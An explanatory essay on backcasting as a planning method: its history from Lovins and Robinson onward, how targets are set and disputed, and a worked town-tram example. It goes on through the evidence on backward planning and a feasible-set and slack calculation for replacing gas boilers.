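# Backcasting from a distant target as a test for present decisions, and when it gives no answer

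## What backcasting is and where it came from

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want, usually decades away, and then work backwards to find steps that could lead there from the present. Planners use it mostly for energy, climate, transport, water and land use, where a decision can still have effects forty years later. In *Consolidating backcasting* (2024), Kishita, Höjer and Quist counted 753 papers published between 1973 and 2022 with the word in the title, abstract or keywords. Statisticians use the word differently, to mean estimating unknown past values from later data.

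Even planners use the word loosely. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) points out that one book on a Dutch technology programme uses it for a general idea, for a whole methodology, and for one step within that methodology. It usually means the whole exercise, from describing the future to drawing up the steps towards it.

### One question, three answers

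Take a town council that must decide whether to widen the main road into the centre.

A forecast is an estimate of what is likely to happen, reasoned forward from the present. The council's engineer takes twenty years of traffic counts, adds the expected growth in population and incomes, and concludes that by 2050 demand for the road will exceed its capacity by a third. The council widens the road on that evidence.

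An exploratory scenario describes a possible future, whether or not it is likely or anyone wants it. The council's planner writes three. In one, the town doubles in size. In another, so many people work from home that the morning rush disappears. In the third, fuel becomes so expensive that families give up their second car. The wider road earns back its cost only if the town doubles, so the council might widen it in stages, or wait.

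The council's backcast starts from a target, which is a future state, quantity or set of conditions. Suppose the target is that in 2050 no more than a quarter of trips into the centre are by car. The planner asks what would have to be true before then. Perhaps a tram line would have to be running by 2040. In that case, construction would have to start by about 2034, and the council would have to keep a strip of land free until then. A pathway is a dated sequence of changes like this one, connecting the present to the target. A milestone is a condition that the pathway requires by a given intermediate date, such as trams running by 2040. The strip of land is the verge that the wider road would take up, so the council has a reason against widening that it would not have found from the traffic counts or the three stories.

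The three answers are compatible. The engineer may be right about what will happen if the council carries on as before. Kishita and colleagues, following a classification that Börjeson and colleagues proposed in 2006, separate the approaches by whether the planner starts by asking what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. They add that a planner can ask the last question without valuing the target. For example, a civil servant can backcast from a target that parliament set, even if she privately thinks it foolish.

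Backcasting relies on prediction, though some descriptions of it come close to suggesting otherwise. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, contrast forecasting models, in which the future follows from a set of initial conditions, with backcasts, which leave room for what people intend. They think a backcast is mainly a way of finding ideas and that readers should judge it as such. But The Cynefin Co, a research and strategy firm, points out in its blog post *Backcasting* (2012) that backcasting assumes causality just as forecasting does. A planner who claims that trams in 2040 require construction by 2034 is making a causal claim about the future, and can be wrong about it in the same way as an engineer forecasting traffic.

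### From the moon landings to soft energy paths

Governments planned from goals long before the practice had a name. In *Back to the Future*, a study of energy planning in Denmark, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) doubt that anyone can trace its beginning. One early relative is the French movement *La Prospective*, which dates from 1957. Pierre Massé, who brought its methods into the French national plan of the early 1960s, wrote of "making desirable ends a powerful enough lever to act on the present" (translated by Hughes, 2011, in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*).

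Exploratory scenarios have a different origin, which Hughes traces to RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and then to the oil company Shell. In 1972 a team under Pierre Wack showed Shell's managers that no country had both large oil reserves and a motive to pump them faster, which made a squeeze on supply close to certain. Wack's team wanted Shell to be ready, and had no preferred future to aim for.

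The immediate forerunner of backcasting is a distinction Erich Jantsch drew in 1967 between exploratory and normative forecasting. In exploratory forecasting, an analyst reasons forward from current technology. In normative forecasting, someone first sets a goal, which then directs the development of technology. Damsø and colleagues give the Apollo space programme as an example.

This idea became a method in energy policy in the 1970s. Forecasts then usually extended the trend of fast-growing consumption, and planners proposed large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet the growth. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, objected to this approach. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) summarises his argument that nobody can predict energy supply and demand accurately over long periods, and that future demand is a result of present policy. He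 therefore thought it made more sense to choose an objective and work back from it than to let an unwelcome trend continue. Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis" and applied it to what he called soft energy paths, futures with low demand and renewable supply. According to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, these early studies started from a desirable future described by experts and analysed how feasible it was, to show what policies and resources it would require.

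In 1982 the Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method "energy backcasting" and gave it a procedure. On Hughes's reading of his papers, Robinson objected that modellers who present forecasts as objective predictions hide how much present political choices can alter the outcome. This argument is strong for things that governments can influence, such as electricity demand, which depends on prices and building rules, but much weaker for things they can't. Wack had stressed at Shell that events already under way fix some parts of the future, and a planner who treats those parts as open to choice will plan badly.

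### Robinson's six steps

The 1982 procedure had six steps, all in energy terms. According to Quist, the central step was to outline the future economy by modeling its final state. The analyst then wrote an energy demand scenario to match. Hughes says the analyst added up future demands, the efficiencies of the technologies and the options for supply, and made sure that supply and demand balanced. The analyst considered the social, environmental, political and technological implications only at the end.

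In Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) the procedure reappears in a general form that any field can use. Damsø and colleagues list six steps for it as well, and Geurs and van Wee explain what each involves:

1. Determine the objectives: the purpose of the analysis, the period and area it covers, and the number of scenarios.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets, in numbers where possible, so that the analyst has something to measure the result against.
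3. Describe the present system, including what drives it.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning the quantities that the analyst takes as given, such as economic growth, population and fuel prices.
5. Carry out the scenario analysis: describe the end point and some points on the way to it, and revise until the description is consistent.
6. Carry out the impact analysis: work out the social, economic and environmental consequences, compare them with the goals from step 2, and go back to earlier steps if they don't fit.

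Geurs and van Wee add a step before the last one, in which the analyst works out what changes in behaviour, institutions and policy the scenario would need. Step 4 still requires forecasts. For example, an analyst who backcasts a transport system for 2050 needs an estimate of how many people will live there.

In Robinson's approach, an analyst would backcast several energy futures and compare how feasible each was and what each implied for society, the environment and politics. Quist writes that Robinson always insisted the purpose was not to produce blueprints. Comparing a future that runs mainly on nuclear power with one that runs mainly on wind, for example, shows what people would have to accept to have either, but not which one they should build.

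Geurs and van Wee find that Robinson, like most people who backcast after him, paid little attention to the time between the present and the target year. Mander and colleagues found the same gap in Britain, where only two earlier sets of energy scenarios had used backcasting, and both described the end point but not the full transition to it. This may not matter much when comparing distant futures, but it matters a great deal for a decision due this year, because without dates there are no milestones, and a description of 2050 alone is very little help in choosing which contract to sign in the meantime.

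### Sustainability, Sweden and the Netherlands

In his 1990 paper, Robinson also widened the subject by applying backcasting to national problems of environment and development. He proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years. According to Quist, he also noted that planners can start from a future they don't want and ask how to avoid it. Kishita and colleagues date this turn to sustainability to about 1985, after a first decade of work mostly on energy.

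A Swedish agency had supported the study behind the 1990 paper. Swedish researchers had been building scenarios of this kind since the 1970s, in response to the oil crisis, so Lovins and Robinson were not the only inventors of backcasting. The Swedish contribution was largely conceptual, and its best-known statement is Karl Dreborg's *Essence of Backcasting* (1996). Dreborg argued that a forecaster who starts from dominant trends is unlikely to find solutions that break them, and that people's sense of what is possible or reasonable may itself be a major obstacle to change. A good backcast should therefore present options that few people had been considering.

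Robinson's procedure doesn't specify who sets the goals, and in the early studies it was mostly experts. From 1992, a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology brought companies, public interest groups and researchers into the work. Participatory backcasting, in which affected groups help to set the target and plan the steps, spread from there. Quist argues for involving these groups because, besides having a stake in the outcome, they hold knowledge and resources that the plan needs. Philip Vergragt, who took part in the Dutch work, later warned that a shared vision doesn't by itself get anyone to act, and that planners also have to understand the participants' interests, culture and reasons for coming.

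### When the method suits a problem

Dreborg set out conditions under which backcasting is particularly useful, and most later writers repeat them. The problem is complex and persistent, and it needs major change rather than small adjustments. Dominant trends are part of the problem, so a plan that extends them will also extend the problem. Externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, play a large role, and markets don't deal with them satisfactorily. The time horizon is long enough for alternatives that take many years to develop.

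The town's traffic meets these conditions reasonably well. Growth in car use is the trend, and it is also what people complain about. Residents breathe the fumes of other people's journeys, and twenty-five years is long enough to build a tram. Quist says that sustainability problems obviously combine all of these characteristics. That is probably true, but it also shows how easily a problem can meet the conditions, since almost any problem that somebody cares about looks complex and in need of major change. The conditions about trends and the time horizon seem the most useful for telling which problems suit backcasting.

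Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, proposed a more usable check in 2000. They treat forecasting and backcasting as complementary, and first compare the target with the best available forecasts. They backcast only if the forecasts suggest the target is out of reach. In the version Kishita and colleagues describe, a planner who finds the goal reachable without structural change should plan for it in the ordinary way.

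Forecasting is sometimes the more natural tool. Geurs and van Wee report that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sees forecasting as appealing to policymakers when goals are controversial, unknown or apparently unattainable. The Cynefin Co says backcasting suits energy policy because scientists and engineers can establish whether the necessary steps are feasible, even when nobody knows whether voters will support them. When no one can establish feasibility, a planner can still write down a target and a pathway, but has much less reason to believe in the pathway.

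### From planning exercise to test

Robinson's analyst compares futures, but a council or ministry often already has a target, perhaps one written into law, and several proposals for this year's budget. It can use the same backward reasoning by holding the target fixed and varying the present choice. Hughes sees this use already in Robinson's work, where a desirable future, once explicitly defined, justifies present decisions. Vergragt and a co-author wrote in 1998 that backcasting implies "an operational plan for the present".

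The test, then, is to ask of each present option whether, and how easily, the council can still reach the target after taking it. The planner works back from the target along one or more pathways, notes the milestones, and looks at what each option does to them. There are four possible results:

- The option leads toward the target. If the council buys the strip of land now, it secures something that the tram pathway needs.
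- The option leads away from the target. If the council widens the road over the strip, it can still have its tram, but only after tearing up lanes that it has just paid for. This is why the test includes "how easily" as well as "whether".
- The option makes no difference. The council can replace the streetlights or leave them, and the share of trips by car in 2050 will be the same.
- The option has an unknown effect. A large car park at the edge of town, with a bus to the centre, might get drivers used to leaving the car behind. It might also persuade families who would have managed without a car to keep one, and then some of them will drive all the way in.

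For both the streetlights and the car park, the test gives the council no reason to prefer one present option to another, but the council should still treat the two cases differently. It can decide about the streetlights on cost and appearance, without considering 2050. For the car park, it would first have to find out, if it can, what drivers do once the car park is there.

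## Setting the target, and what happens when it is vague or disputed

The council could sort its options because it had a measurable target, which was that no more than a quarter of trips into the centre would be by car in 2050. Somebody had to choose that figure, because it could not be derived from traffic counts. In *The Field of Scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo call this choice explicitly normative, meaning that it depends on what people want. Analysts usually take the values from outside the exercise, either from a formal study, such as an expert panel's advice on carbon emissions, or from a survey of affected groups. Planners can state a target in several forms, and the form affects how many present options the test can reject.

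### From a full picture to a single figure

The fullest kind of target is a detailed image of a future society. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, reprint one called Rising Choir, set in 2045. Humanoid robots, about two per person, do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. Solar power and batteries cost a tenth of what they did two decades earlier. An open-source AI tool, V.O.I.C.E., gathers the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on anything from a drinking fountain to an international treaty.

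With an image like this, a planner can reject many present options. For example, a government that lets one company own the main platform for public debate is moving away from a 2045 in which developers around the world maintain that platform in the open. The image leaves the route to 2045 open but fixes most other things, including details that nobody wants for their own sake. For instance, its robots can't receive software updates over the air because of past security problems. A planner who took this literally would object to any robot standard that relies on remote updates, even if engineers had solved the security problem by 2030.

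A numerical target for a given year fixes much less. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) compares four backcasting studies. One of them, the Dutch COOL project, started from an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and used two different pictures of the future, one that relied on markets and one that relied on society's ability to adapt. The target rules out any 2050 in which the country emits more than a fifth of its base-year level, but it leaves open almost everything else about life there.

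Numerical targets can conflict with each other. The European transport project POSSUM, which Goeminne and Mutombo use as their example, aimed for 25% less carbon dioxide and no public subsidy for any form of transport. A town tram would probably reduce emissions, but many trams need public money, and the subsidy target would rule those out.

A limit on a running total covers a whole period, not just its last year. Suppose the town has one landfill site with room for another 400,000 tonnes, and the council wants it to last until 2050. At the present 30,000 tonnes a year, the site will be full in just over thirteen years. The council can cut waste sharply now or by a bit more each year, using any mixture of recycling, composting and burning. But it can't put off all change until the 2040s, which a target for waste in 2050 alone would allow. Climate planners set the same kind of limit when they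 budget the total carbon dioxide a country may still emit.

### Principles, and futures to avoid

Planners can also set conditions that any acceptable future must meet, without describing a particular one. The best-known set comes from Sweden, where in the late 1980s a network of scientists under Karl-Henrik Robèrt, a cancer researcher, grew frustrated with endless public debates about health and the environment. They tried to write down what they could agree a sustainable society requires, and needed more than twenty drafts. The king endorsed the result, and a copy went to every Swedish household. Chad Park, an adviser at the Canadian branch of The Natural Step, the non-profit that grew out of this work, gave this account to a parliamentary committee (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2008).

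Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles*, set out a way of planning backwards from such principles. The current version has four, which the framework's developers explain in Alliance-SSD's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD)*. In a sustainable society:

1. Substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, do not keep building up in nature.
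2. Substances that society produces, such as CFCs and hormone-disrupting chemicals, do not keep building up either.
3. People do not keep degrading nature by physical means, such as large-scale clear-cutting and overfishing.
4. People do not live under conditions that systematically undermine their capacity to meet their needs, such as abuses of political or economic power.

The developers arrived at these principles by asking how, at the most basic level, human activity does damage, and then inserting a "not" into each answer. They wanted every principle to be necessary for sustainability and the whole set to be sufficient. They also wanted the principles not to overlap, which makes it easier to find a separate measure of progress for each.

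The principles leave many choices open. Park told the committee that the first doesn't forbid mining and the second doesn't forbid chemicals. A company may use metals and synthetic compounds as long as it recovers them and doesn't let them accumulate in air, water or soil.

They can still count against a particular investment. A speaker on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, gave the example of the refrigerator maker Electrolux. New laws were going to force the company to give up CFCs, coolants that damage the ozone layer. It was about to invest heavily in HCFCs, a related family of chemicals, and used the Natural Step principles to work on the problem. HCFCs do less harm than CFCs, so a planner looking for an improvement on the present might well have accepted them. They look much worse under the second principle, because a long-lived synthetic gas that leaks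 from millions of refrigerators will build up in the air.

Because the developers began with causes of harm, their principles resemble the unwanted futures that Robinson also allowed planners to start from. The council might start from a 2050 in which most shops in the centre have closed, and work out how that could happen. Perhaps a retail park opens on the ring road, customers drive there instead, and rents in the centre fall too late to keep the shops open. Aiming to avoid this future rules out planning permission for the retail park, but leaves open every 2050 in which the shops survive, including dull ones.

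Avoiding a future can be harder than reaching one, because the council has to block every pathway that leads there instead of finding just one. The shops may close because of online sales even if nobody builds the retail park.

### The price of detail, and of generality

The Natural Step's founders turned to principles because they didn't want to plan from detailed scenarios alone. Alliance-SSD lists four problems with such scenarios. Large groups find it hard to agree on them. Technology and culture change, so committing early to very specific assumptions may be unwise. It is also hard to know whether the society a scenario describes would be sustainable, or to compare plans that lead to different scenarios.

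As an image of the future becomes more detailed, the chance that all its assumptions will hold falls quickly. If an image contains ten independent assumptions about technology and taste, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all ten will hold is only about 11%.

The developers compare good planning to chess. A strong player knows what checkmate requires and looks for moves that bring it closer, rather than steering towards an exact arrangement of the pieces. The comparison is a little generous to their method, because both players in a chess game accept the definition of checkmate and can see when it has happened.

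Sustainability is harder to define. Upham (2000), in *Scientific consensus on sustainability*, compared the Natural Step with other sets of principles and concluded that the Natural Step only appears to express a scientific consensus. The other sets differ widely in purpose and implications. The Natural Step is ambiguous about how to assess risk. It also makes the controversial implication that the physical scale of the economy should stop growing, except for biodegradable material. Upham adds that anyone who turns a theory of sustainability into working rules must choose which features of the world to sustain, and that this choice is a value judgement whatever the theory's scientific content.

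Companies and governments took up the principles anyway. Upham explains this partly by calling them a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that different groups can share while each understands it in its own way. A mining company and an environmental group can both support the first principle as long as they don't have to agree on how much mercury in a lake counts as a build-up. They will have that argument when the company applies for a permit. A general target often postpones a dispute that a detailed one would have started at once.

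A target can be so general that it excludes nothing. The Brundtland report, which popularized the term "sustainable development" in 1987, defined it as meeting present needs without making future generations less able to meet theirs. The Natural Step's developers find that this definition gives no guidance on how to design a sustainable society. In the town, the engineer can argue that people need to get to work, and the tram's supporters can argue that their grandchildren will need clean air, so neither the wider road nor the tram clearly fails the definition.

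Canadian legislators have worked with both tighter and looser wording. In 2008 John Godfrey, a Liberal member of parliament, put the Natural Step's three ecological principles into a bill that led to the country's Federal Sustainable Development Act. A later bill to amend that act (Parliament of Canada, 2017) instead contains the principle of "an ecologically efficient use of natural, social and economic resources". A programme that steadily raised the level of mercury in fish would fail under Godfrey's wording whatever else it achieved, but a minister could defend it under the later wording as an efficient use of resources. However, a government speaker recorded on openparliament.ca recalled Godfrey himself warning about the risk of prescribing too closely what the national strategy should contain.

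### Twelve people and two good futures

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute brought 12 people to RAND's Washington office for seven hours to work backwards from a 2045 in which AI had made life much better. They included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with one of the two organisations.

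Participants in Road to Zero, an earlier RAND study, already wanted to eliminate road deaths. The AI group had no such common goal and no time to develop one, so Lempert and colleagues supplied two scenarios. One group received Rising Choir, and the other received The Singularis, in which people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group had to imagine having written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its scenario came about, a future that would have surprised people in 2025. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson for each group as if the book were real.

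The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing the scenario. Its members doubted that a tool like V.O.I.C.E. would value expert information, and they noted that TikTok, which they saw as a present-day parallel, belongs to a single organisation. They also questioned the twentyfold growth of the world economy, or about 16% a year for twenty years. They thought falling populations would make such growth even harder, since China's population might drop to 700 million by 2060.

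The Singularis group got further, sketching a pathway in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic illness, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond restoring health. But its members challenged the ten-hour week because some people find satisfaction and status in their work. Research can't settle whether people ought to want a ten-hour week, although an economist could investigate whether 16% growth is possible.

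Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and monopolies. In the afternoon the groups argued less about the scenarios and more about institutions. The Rising Choir group discussed how people have coordinated complicated activities without a state directing them. The Singularis group discussed how governments with little expertise of their own could regulate AI.

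Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped to shift the discussion, and they may have. But the workshop had no comparison group and no formal evaluation. Participants had also received thirty pages on the cases beforehand, so the cases may already have influenced the morning's discussion. And after spending the morning on their objections, participants may well have been ready to move on to another subject anyway.

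By the end, the participants had discussed rules that balance innovation with the public good, new approaches to antitrust, more flexible regulation, and international cooperation. These are reasonable suggestions, but it is hard to see which present options they would exclude, or why reaching them would require starting from 2045. The concern about monopolies may have come more from the case study on monopolies than from either scenario.

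The organisers recommend that participants in future workshops create their own scenarios, even if this takes two days, because they would then feel more ownership of the result. They also want more detailed scenarios backed by data, and a wider range of participants, including ordinary citizens. More detail would give people more to dispute, so the organisers suggest that researchers could draft the scenarios and participants could adapt them before the backcasting starts. They also suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing workshops with and without the historical cases, to find out whether history makes a difference.

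### When the target gives no guidance

Vagueness and disagreement can each leave the council with no guidance, and they need different remedies. Suppose the target is "a liveable centre in 2050". The engineer thinks a wider road would end the queues and make the centre more liveable, while a resident thinks a tram would. Each can apply the test in good faith and reach the answer they started with. The council can check for this by asking which current proposals the target would rule out. If nobody can name one, the council needs a narrower target before backcasting further.

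Now suppose the residents want only a quarter of trips to be by car, while the shopkeepers want twice as many visitors, however they arrive. Both targets are clear, but the test counts against the wider road on the residents' target and may favour it on the shopkeepers'. More precise wording won't help because the two groups want different things. The council has to choose between them or negotiate a compromise.

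It may not have to do so this year. If a tram could bring in the extra visitors too, both groups may be content to keep the verge free for now. Lempert and colleagues hope for something similar with AI. In their view, people will disagree about the ideal future but may still identify near-term policies compatible with many versions of it.

People may also change what they want once they see what it involves. Wilson and colleagues describe a study of the region around Vancouver in which policymakers made choices that reflected their values, and a computer model calculated the future that would result. The policymakers could then revise their choices, which taught them about the trade-offs. A shopkeeper who wants twice as many visitors might reconsider after seeing how much of the centre would have to become parking.

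### What people in 2050 or 2100 will want

Even a clear target that everyone in the town supports may not suit their descendants, because nobody knows what those descendants will value. A council backcasting in 1960 from the town it wanted in 2000 might well have chosen wide roads and a car for every family, and torn up its tram lines to get there. Larsson (2019), in *Guiding Sustainability Transitions*, treats sustainability as an "essentially contested" idea whose meaning people should negotiate in their own time and place. If so, people today can't settle that meaning on behalf of people in 2100.

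The objection is stronger against more distant targets. Many of the people who will live in the town in 2050 are already alive, and although they may change their minds, the council can ask them what they want. It can't ask the residents of 2125. The objection is also stronger against detailed images than against general principles. People in 2125 may have no interest in a ten-hour week, but they will almost certainly want clean air.

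Backcasters reply that a target needn't be final. Alliance-SSD notes that planners may reassess both the scenario and the plan as events unfold. Goeminne and Mutombo add that analysts may revise their image of the future after working out the pathways to it. The council could adopt its target for car trips now and review it in 2035, when some of today's schoolchildren will be old enough to sit on the council.

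This is a good reply for choices that later residents can undo. If the council keeps the verge free and the residents of 2040 turn out to prefer cars, they can still widen the road. But they couldn't bring back a row of old houses that the council had demolished to make room for the tram.

Revision also makes it easy to cheat. A council that falls behind can lower its target and claim that new information justified the change. The council can make this harder by writing down at the start what would justify a change, such as new evidence about health or a lasting shift in what residents want, and by agreeing that a missed milestone is not enough.

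## Working backwards from the target to the present

Once the council has a target for 2050, it still has to work out what that target requires of this year's decisions. Karl Schroeder, a novelist who also runs backcasting workshops, describes a procedure for this in *Backcasting: Planning Backward*. Participants first describe how the target differs from the present. They then describe the situation immediately before the target and what made that situation possible, and continue backwards in small steps until they reach today. MediaLAB Amsterdam, a Dutch design lab, tells participants in a method card to note the difficulties and the resources they will need along the way, and never to skip a step.

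The town's chain already runs from trams in 2040 back to the start of construction in 2034, which allows six years for building. A workshop would fill in the smaller steps. Before the trams can run, the council needs a finished line, a depot and trained drivers. Before construction starts, it needs a contractor, and before it can hire one it needs a permit, the money and the strip of land.

### Where the chain breaks

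Schroeder calls the result "usually a recipe for chaos". Participants describe the target as if it had always existed, disagree about what success means, or use the same word for different things. They also skip steps. In his example, a group is conspiring in a beer hall one year and seizes power the next. The town's equivalent would be a chart on which the council has no money for a tram in 2033 and starts building one in 2034. Such a gap is easy to miss because each entry looks reasonable on its own.

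Most situations could have come about in several ways, which is a harder problem. Schroeder tried to work back from a world in which democracy has recovered from semi-authoritarian rule. He gave that world nine features, such as a free press and a reformed tax system, and took them away a few at a time. He found no single necessary sequence and ended up describing one of many possible routes.

Workshop participants have to say what *must* be true beforehand, but they often name something that only *could* be true. A tram service needs a finished track, but the city might meet its target for car trips without a tram, by combining buses, cycle lanes and a charge for driving into the centre. The milestone of starting construction by 2034 therefore binds the council only if it has already chosen the tram. If nobody notices that this was a choice, the council may turn down the wider road for the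 sake of a tram that it never compared with buses.

Working backwards saves effort when few routes lead to the target. A traveller who has to reach a remote village by Friday can start from the one bus that goes there and ignore the rest. Working backwards helps much less for someone who wants to be content at sixty, because many different routes could lead there.

Quist studied three Dutch backcasting projects, on alternatives to meat, household food and rural land use. In all three, the backward step had fewer worked-out methods and tools than the other steps, and people often did it by intuition. In a related European project on households, the organisers had expected to fit all the backward reasoning into one workshop, but it spread over much of the project. Quist called for new methods and suggested starting with a structured list of questions.

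Kishita and colleagues, who include Quist, have since described a "what-how-who" analysis for this step. For the tram, the group would write down what has to change (the line needs funding), how (through a national grant) and who has to act (the transport ministry). This makes it harder to skip the steps between having no money and starting construction. But they add that much of the knowledge about running such workshops is still tacit, meaning that experienced organisers have it but nobody has written it down. Two groups with the same target can still produce different chains, and there is no agreed way to tell which is better.

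### Do people plan better backwards?

Guides to project management recommend backward planning for much smaller jobs too, on the grounds that it shows people steps and obstacles they would otherwise miss. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested this idea in four experiments on the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. One cause seems to be that people plan by imagining a smooth story in which each step leads to the next without interruption, and planning in reverse might disrupt that story.

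In the first experiment, 232 psychology students imagined that it was two o'clock on a Saturday afternoon and that they had a date at an expensive restaurant at eight. Each student wrote a plan for getting ready, on a timeline of half-hour slots. The researchers told one randomly chosen group to start with the last step and work back, told another to start with the first step, and gave the rest no direction. All of them then predicted when they would be ready. The paper's *Supplemental Results* give these averages for the 179 women:

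| | Backward | Forward | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, minutes before the date | 32 | 40 | 44 |
| Starting, minutes before the date | 162 | 192 | 198 |
| Minutes spent getting ready | 135 | 150 | 147 |
| Steps in the plan | 13.3 | 12.5 | 11.4 |

The women who planned backwards expected to be ready 8 to 12 minutes later than the others. They also reported more new insights and more possible obstacles. But they expected to start about half an hour later and to spend slightly less time getting ready, so it isn't obvious that their plans were more realistic. Nobody went on a date, so the plans couldn't be compared with what happened.

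People who planned backward predicted later finishing times in all four experiments. The fourth was the only one in which Wiese and colleagues also asked people when they had actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were more accurate. The evidence that backward planning makes predictions more accurate therefore comes from one experiment.

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* that people who planned backwards were more motivated, felt less time pressure and had higher expectations of reaching their goal than people who planned forwards. This is compatible with the later finishing times, since someone can expect to finish late and still be confident of finishing. The added motivation can help a planner, but a group that leaves the workshop more confident hasn't necessarily found a better pathway.

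In these experiments, one person makes the plan, carries it out and knows roughly what steps it involves. A tram line needs a ministry, a contractor and the support of several councils that voters haven't elected yet. Wiese and colleagues also cite evidence that a similar technique, breaking a task into its parts, corrects predictions less well for tasks in the distant future. Working backwards probably still helps people notice steps and obstacles in long-term planning, which is useful in a workshop. But the experiments give little reason to trust a 25-year pathway more because its planners started from the target.

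### Running the chain forwards

For large projects, reference class forecasting is a better supported correction. The planner looks up how long comparable projects took and predicts from those. Wiese and colleagues report that tests of this method on big construction projects found smaller overruns in time and cost. If trams in similar towns took nine years to build, the council's six-year estimate is too short, and construction would have to start in 2031.

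In *Determinism and backcasting in future studies*, Höjer and Mattsson (2000) compare the target with forecasts before they backcast. They spend much of the paper criticising forecasting habits in transport research, such as the assumption that people's average daily travel time stays more or less constant whatever happens to the transport system. They think such supposed laws are too deterministic and can hide useful measures from planners. They still conclude that backcasters need forecasts, and they discuss how models can help to analyse the path to an image of the future.

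Forecasting can also check a finished backcast. The planner takes the first step as given, reasons forwards, and sees whether the later steps follow. The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues did something like this with a set of scenarios for 2090. They worked back from 2090 to 2060 and from 2060 to 2035, then forecast from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. If the forecast arrives at a different 2060, at least one link is wrong or missing.

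*Backcasting and Sustainable transport scenarios for 2050* (2015), a set of lecture slides from the Swedish technical university KTH, shows how backcasting can be useful at an early stage. In the reference projection, the average Swede would use 11.7 megawatt-hours of energy for transport in 2050, hardly less than the 12.5 used in 2000. A 2050 scenario that met the climate target allowed only 4.6. The slides conclude that better vehicles and cleaner energy were necessary, but that the growth of road and air travel would also have to slow sharply.

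A forward check can also reject a good pathway for a bad reason. If the town's traffic model assumes that people keep their total travel time constant, it will predict that residents who save ten minutes on the tram will use that time to travel further. The council should find out which assumption made the pathway fail before rejecting it.

According to the KTH slides, surprises will upset any exact path to 2050, so planners should mainly make sure that long-lived structures such as roads and railways don't lead to dead ends. On this view, the council can judge this year's decision by whether it leaves a way to reach the target, without knowing what will happen in 2043.

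### The feasible set

In a passage that The Cynefin Co reproduces, Robinson wrote that the analyst works backwards from the desired future partly to determine its "physical feasibility".

The feasible set at a given date is the set of all states from which the target can still be reached in time. Write x for the state of the system in some year, meaning everything about it that matters for the target, and u for what the planner does that year. A rule f gives the state one year later, f(x, u). If K is the set of states that meet the target in the final year T, the planner can build the feasible sets F one year at a time, starting from the end:

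- F(T) = K
- F(t) = every state x for which at least one available action u puts f(x, u) inside F(t + 1)

The second line is the workshop question in symbols, except that it includes every possible predecessor, not only the one somebody thought of. A present option u passes the test if the state it produces, f(x, u), lies in F(1). Widening the road over the strip damages the tram pathway, but it passes if the council could still hit its target with buses and a charge for driving.

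Slack is the longest time the planner can do nothing and still be inside the feasible set, where the target remains reachable. It also roughly measures how easily the target can still be reached, which is part of the test. If two options both pass, one that leaves eight years of slack is safer than one that leaves six months.

### Twenty million boilers

Suppose a government wants to replace all 20 million gas boilers in the country within 25 years, and installers can replace at most 1 million a year. The job takes at least 20 years, which leaves 5 years of slack. After t years, the target is still within reach if no more than (25 − t) million boilers are left. If installers have replaced none after 5 years, 20 million are left, which is exactly the limit. If they still haven't replaced any a year later, the limit is 19 million and the government can no longer meet the target.

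A country probably could not start at full speed. Suppose installers can replace only 0.2 million boilers in the first year, and their capacity then grows by 0.1 million a year until it reaches 1 million in the ninth year. By the end of that year they have replaced 5.4 million boilers, and the remaining 14.6 million take another 14.6 years. The whole job then takes about 24 years, which leaves about 1 year of slack instead of 5.

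The result depends heavily on how fast the trade can grow:

| Yearly growth in capacity | Years needed | Slack in years |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity from the start | 20 | 5 |
| 0.2 million | 22 | 3 |
| 0.1 million | 23.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 million | 26.8 | None; the job finishes 1.8 years late |

In the last row the target is already out of reach, although the government has 25 years left and hasn't yet done anything wrong. A minister who looked only at the number of boilers couldn't see this. The description of the state must also include the number of trained installers, or the feasible set will be wrong.

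How the government waits also matters. If it does nothing for two years and then starts, with capacity growing by 0.1 million a year, it finishes after 25.6 years and fails. If it spends those two years training installers, so that capacity grows even though nobody replaces a boiler, it finishes after 24.1 years and succeeds. On these figures, it could train installers for up to four years before replacing any boilers and still succeed. That estimate is somewhat generous, since installers probably need to practise on real boilers.

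Some of the numbers depend on what people are willing to do. The ceiling of 1 million a year might reflect how many apprentices the government will pay for. If it paid for more and let capacity keep growing to 1.5 million, the job would take 19.4 years, leaving 5.6 years of slack. Two ministers who agree on everything about boilers and installers could still disagree about whether the target is within reach, because they have different views of which actions are available. In real plans, the deadlines also depend on how long the equipment lasts.

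### Finding the cheapest way through

Many options usually pass the test, and passing doesn't rank them. A planner who can also measure what each option uses, such as money or time, can look for the one that reaches the target using the least. Engineers call this an optimal control problem, and they solve problems of the same form to get a spacecraft into orbit on the least fuel.

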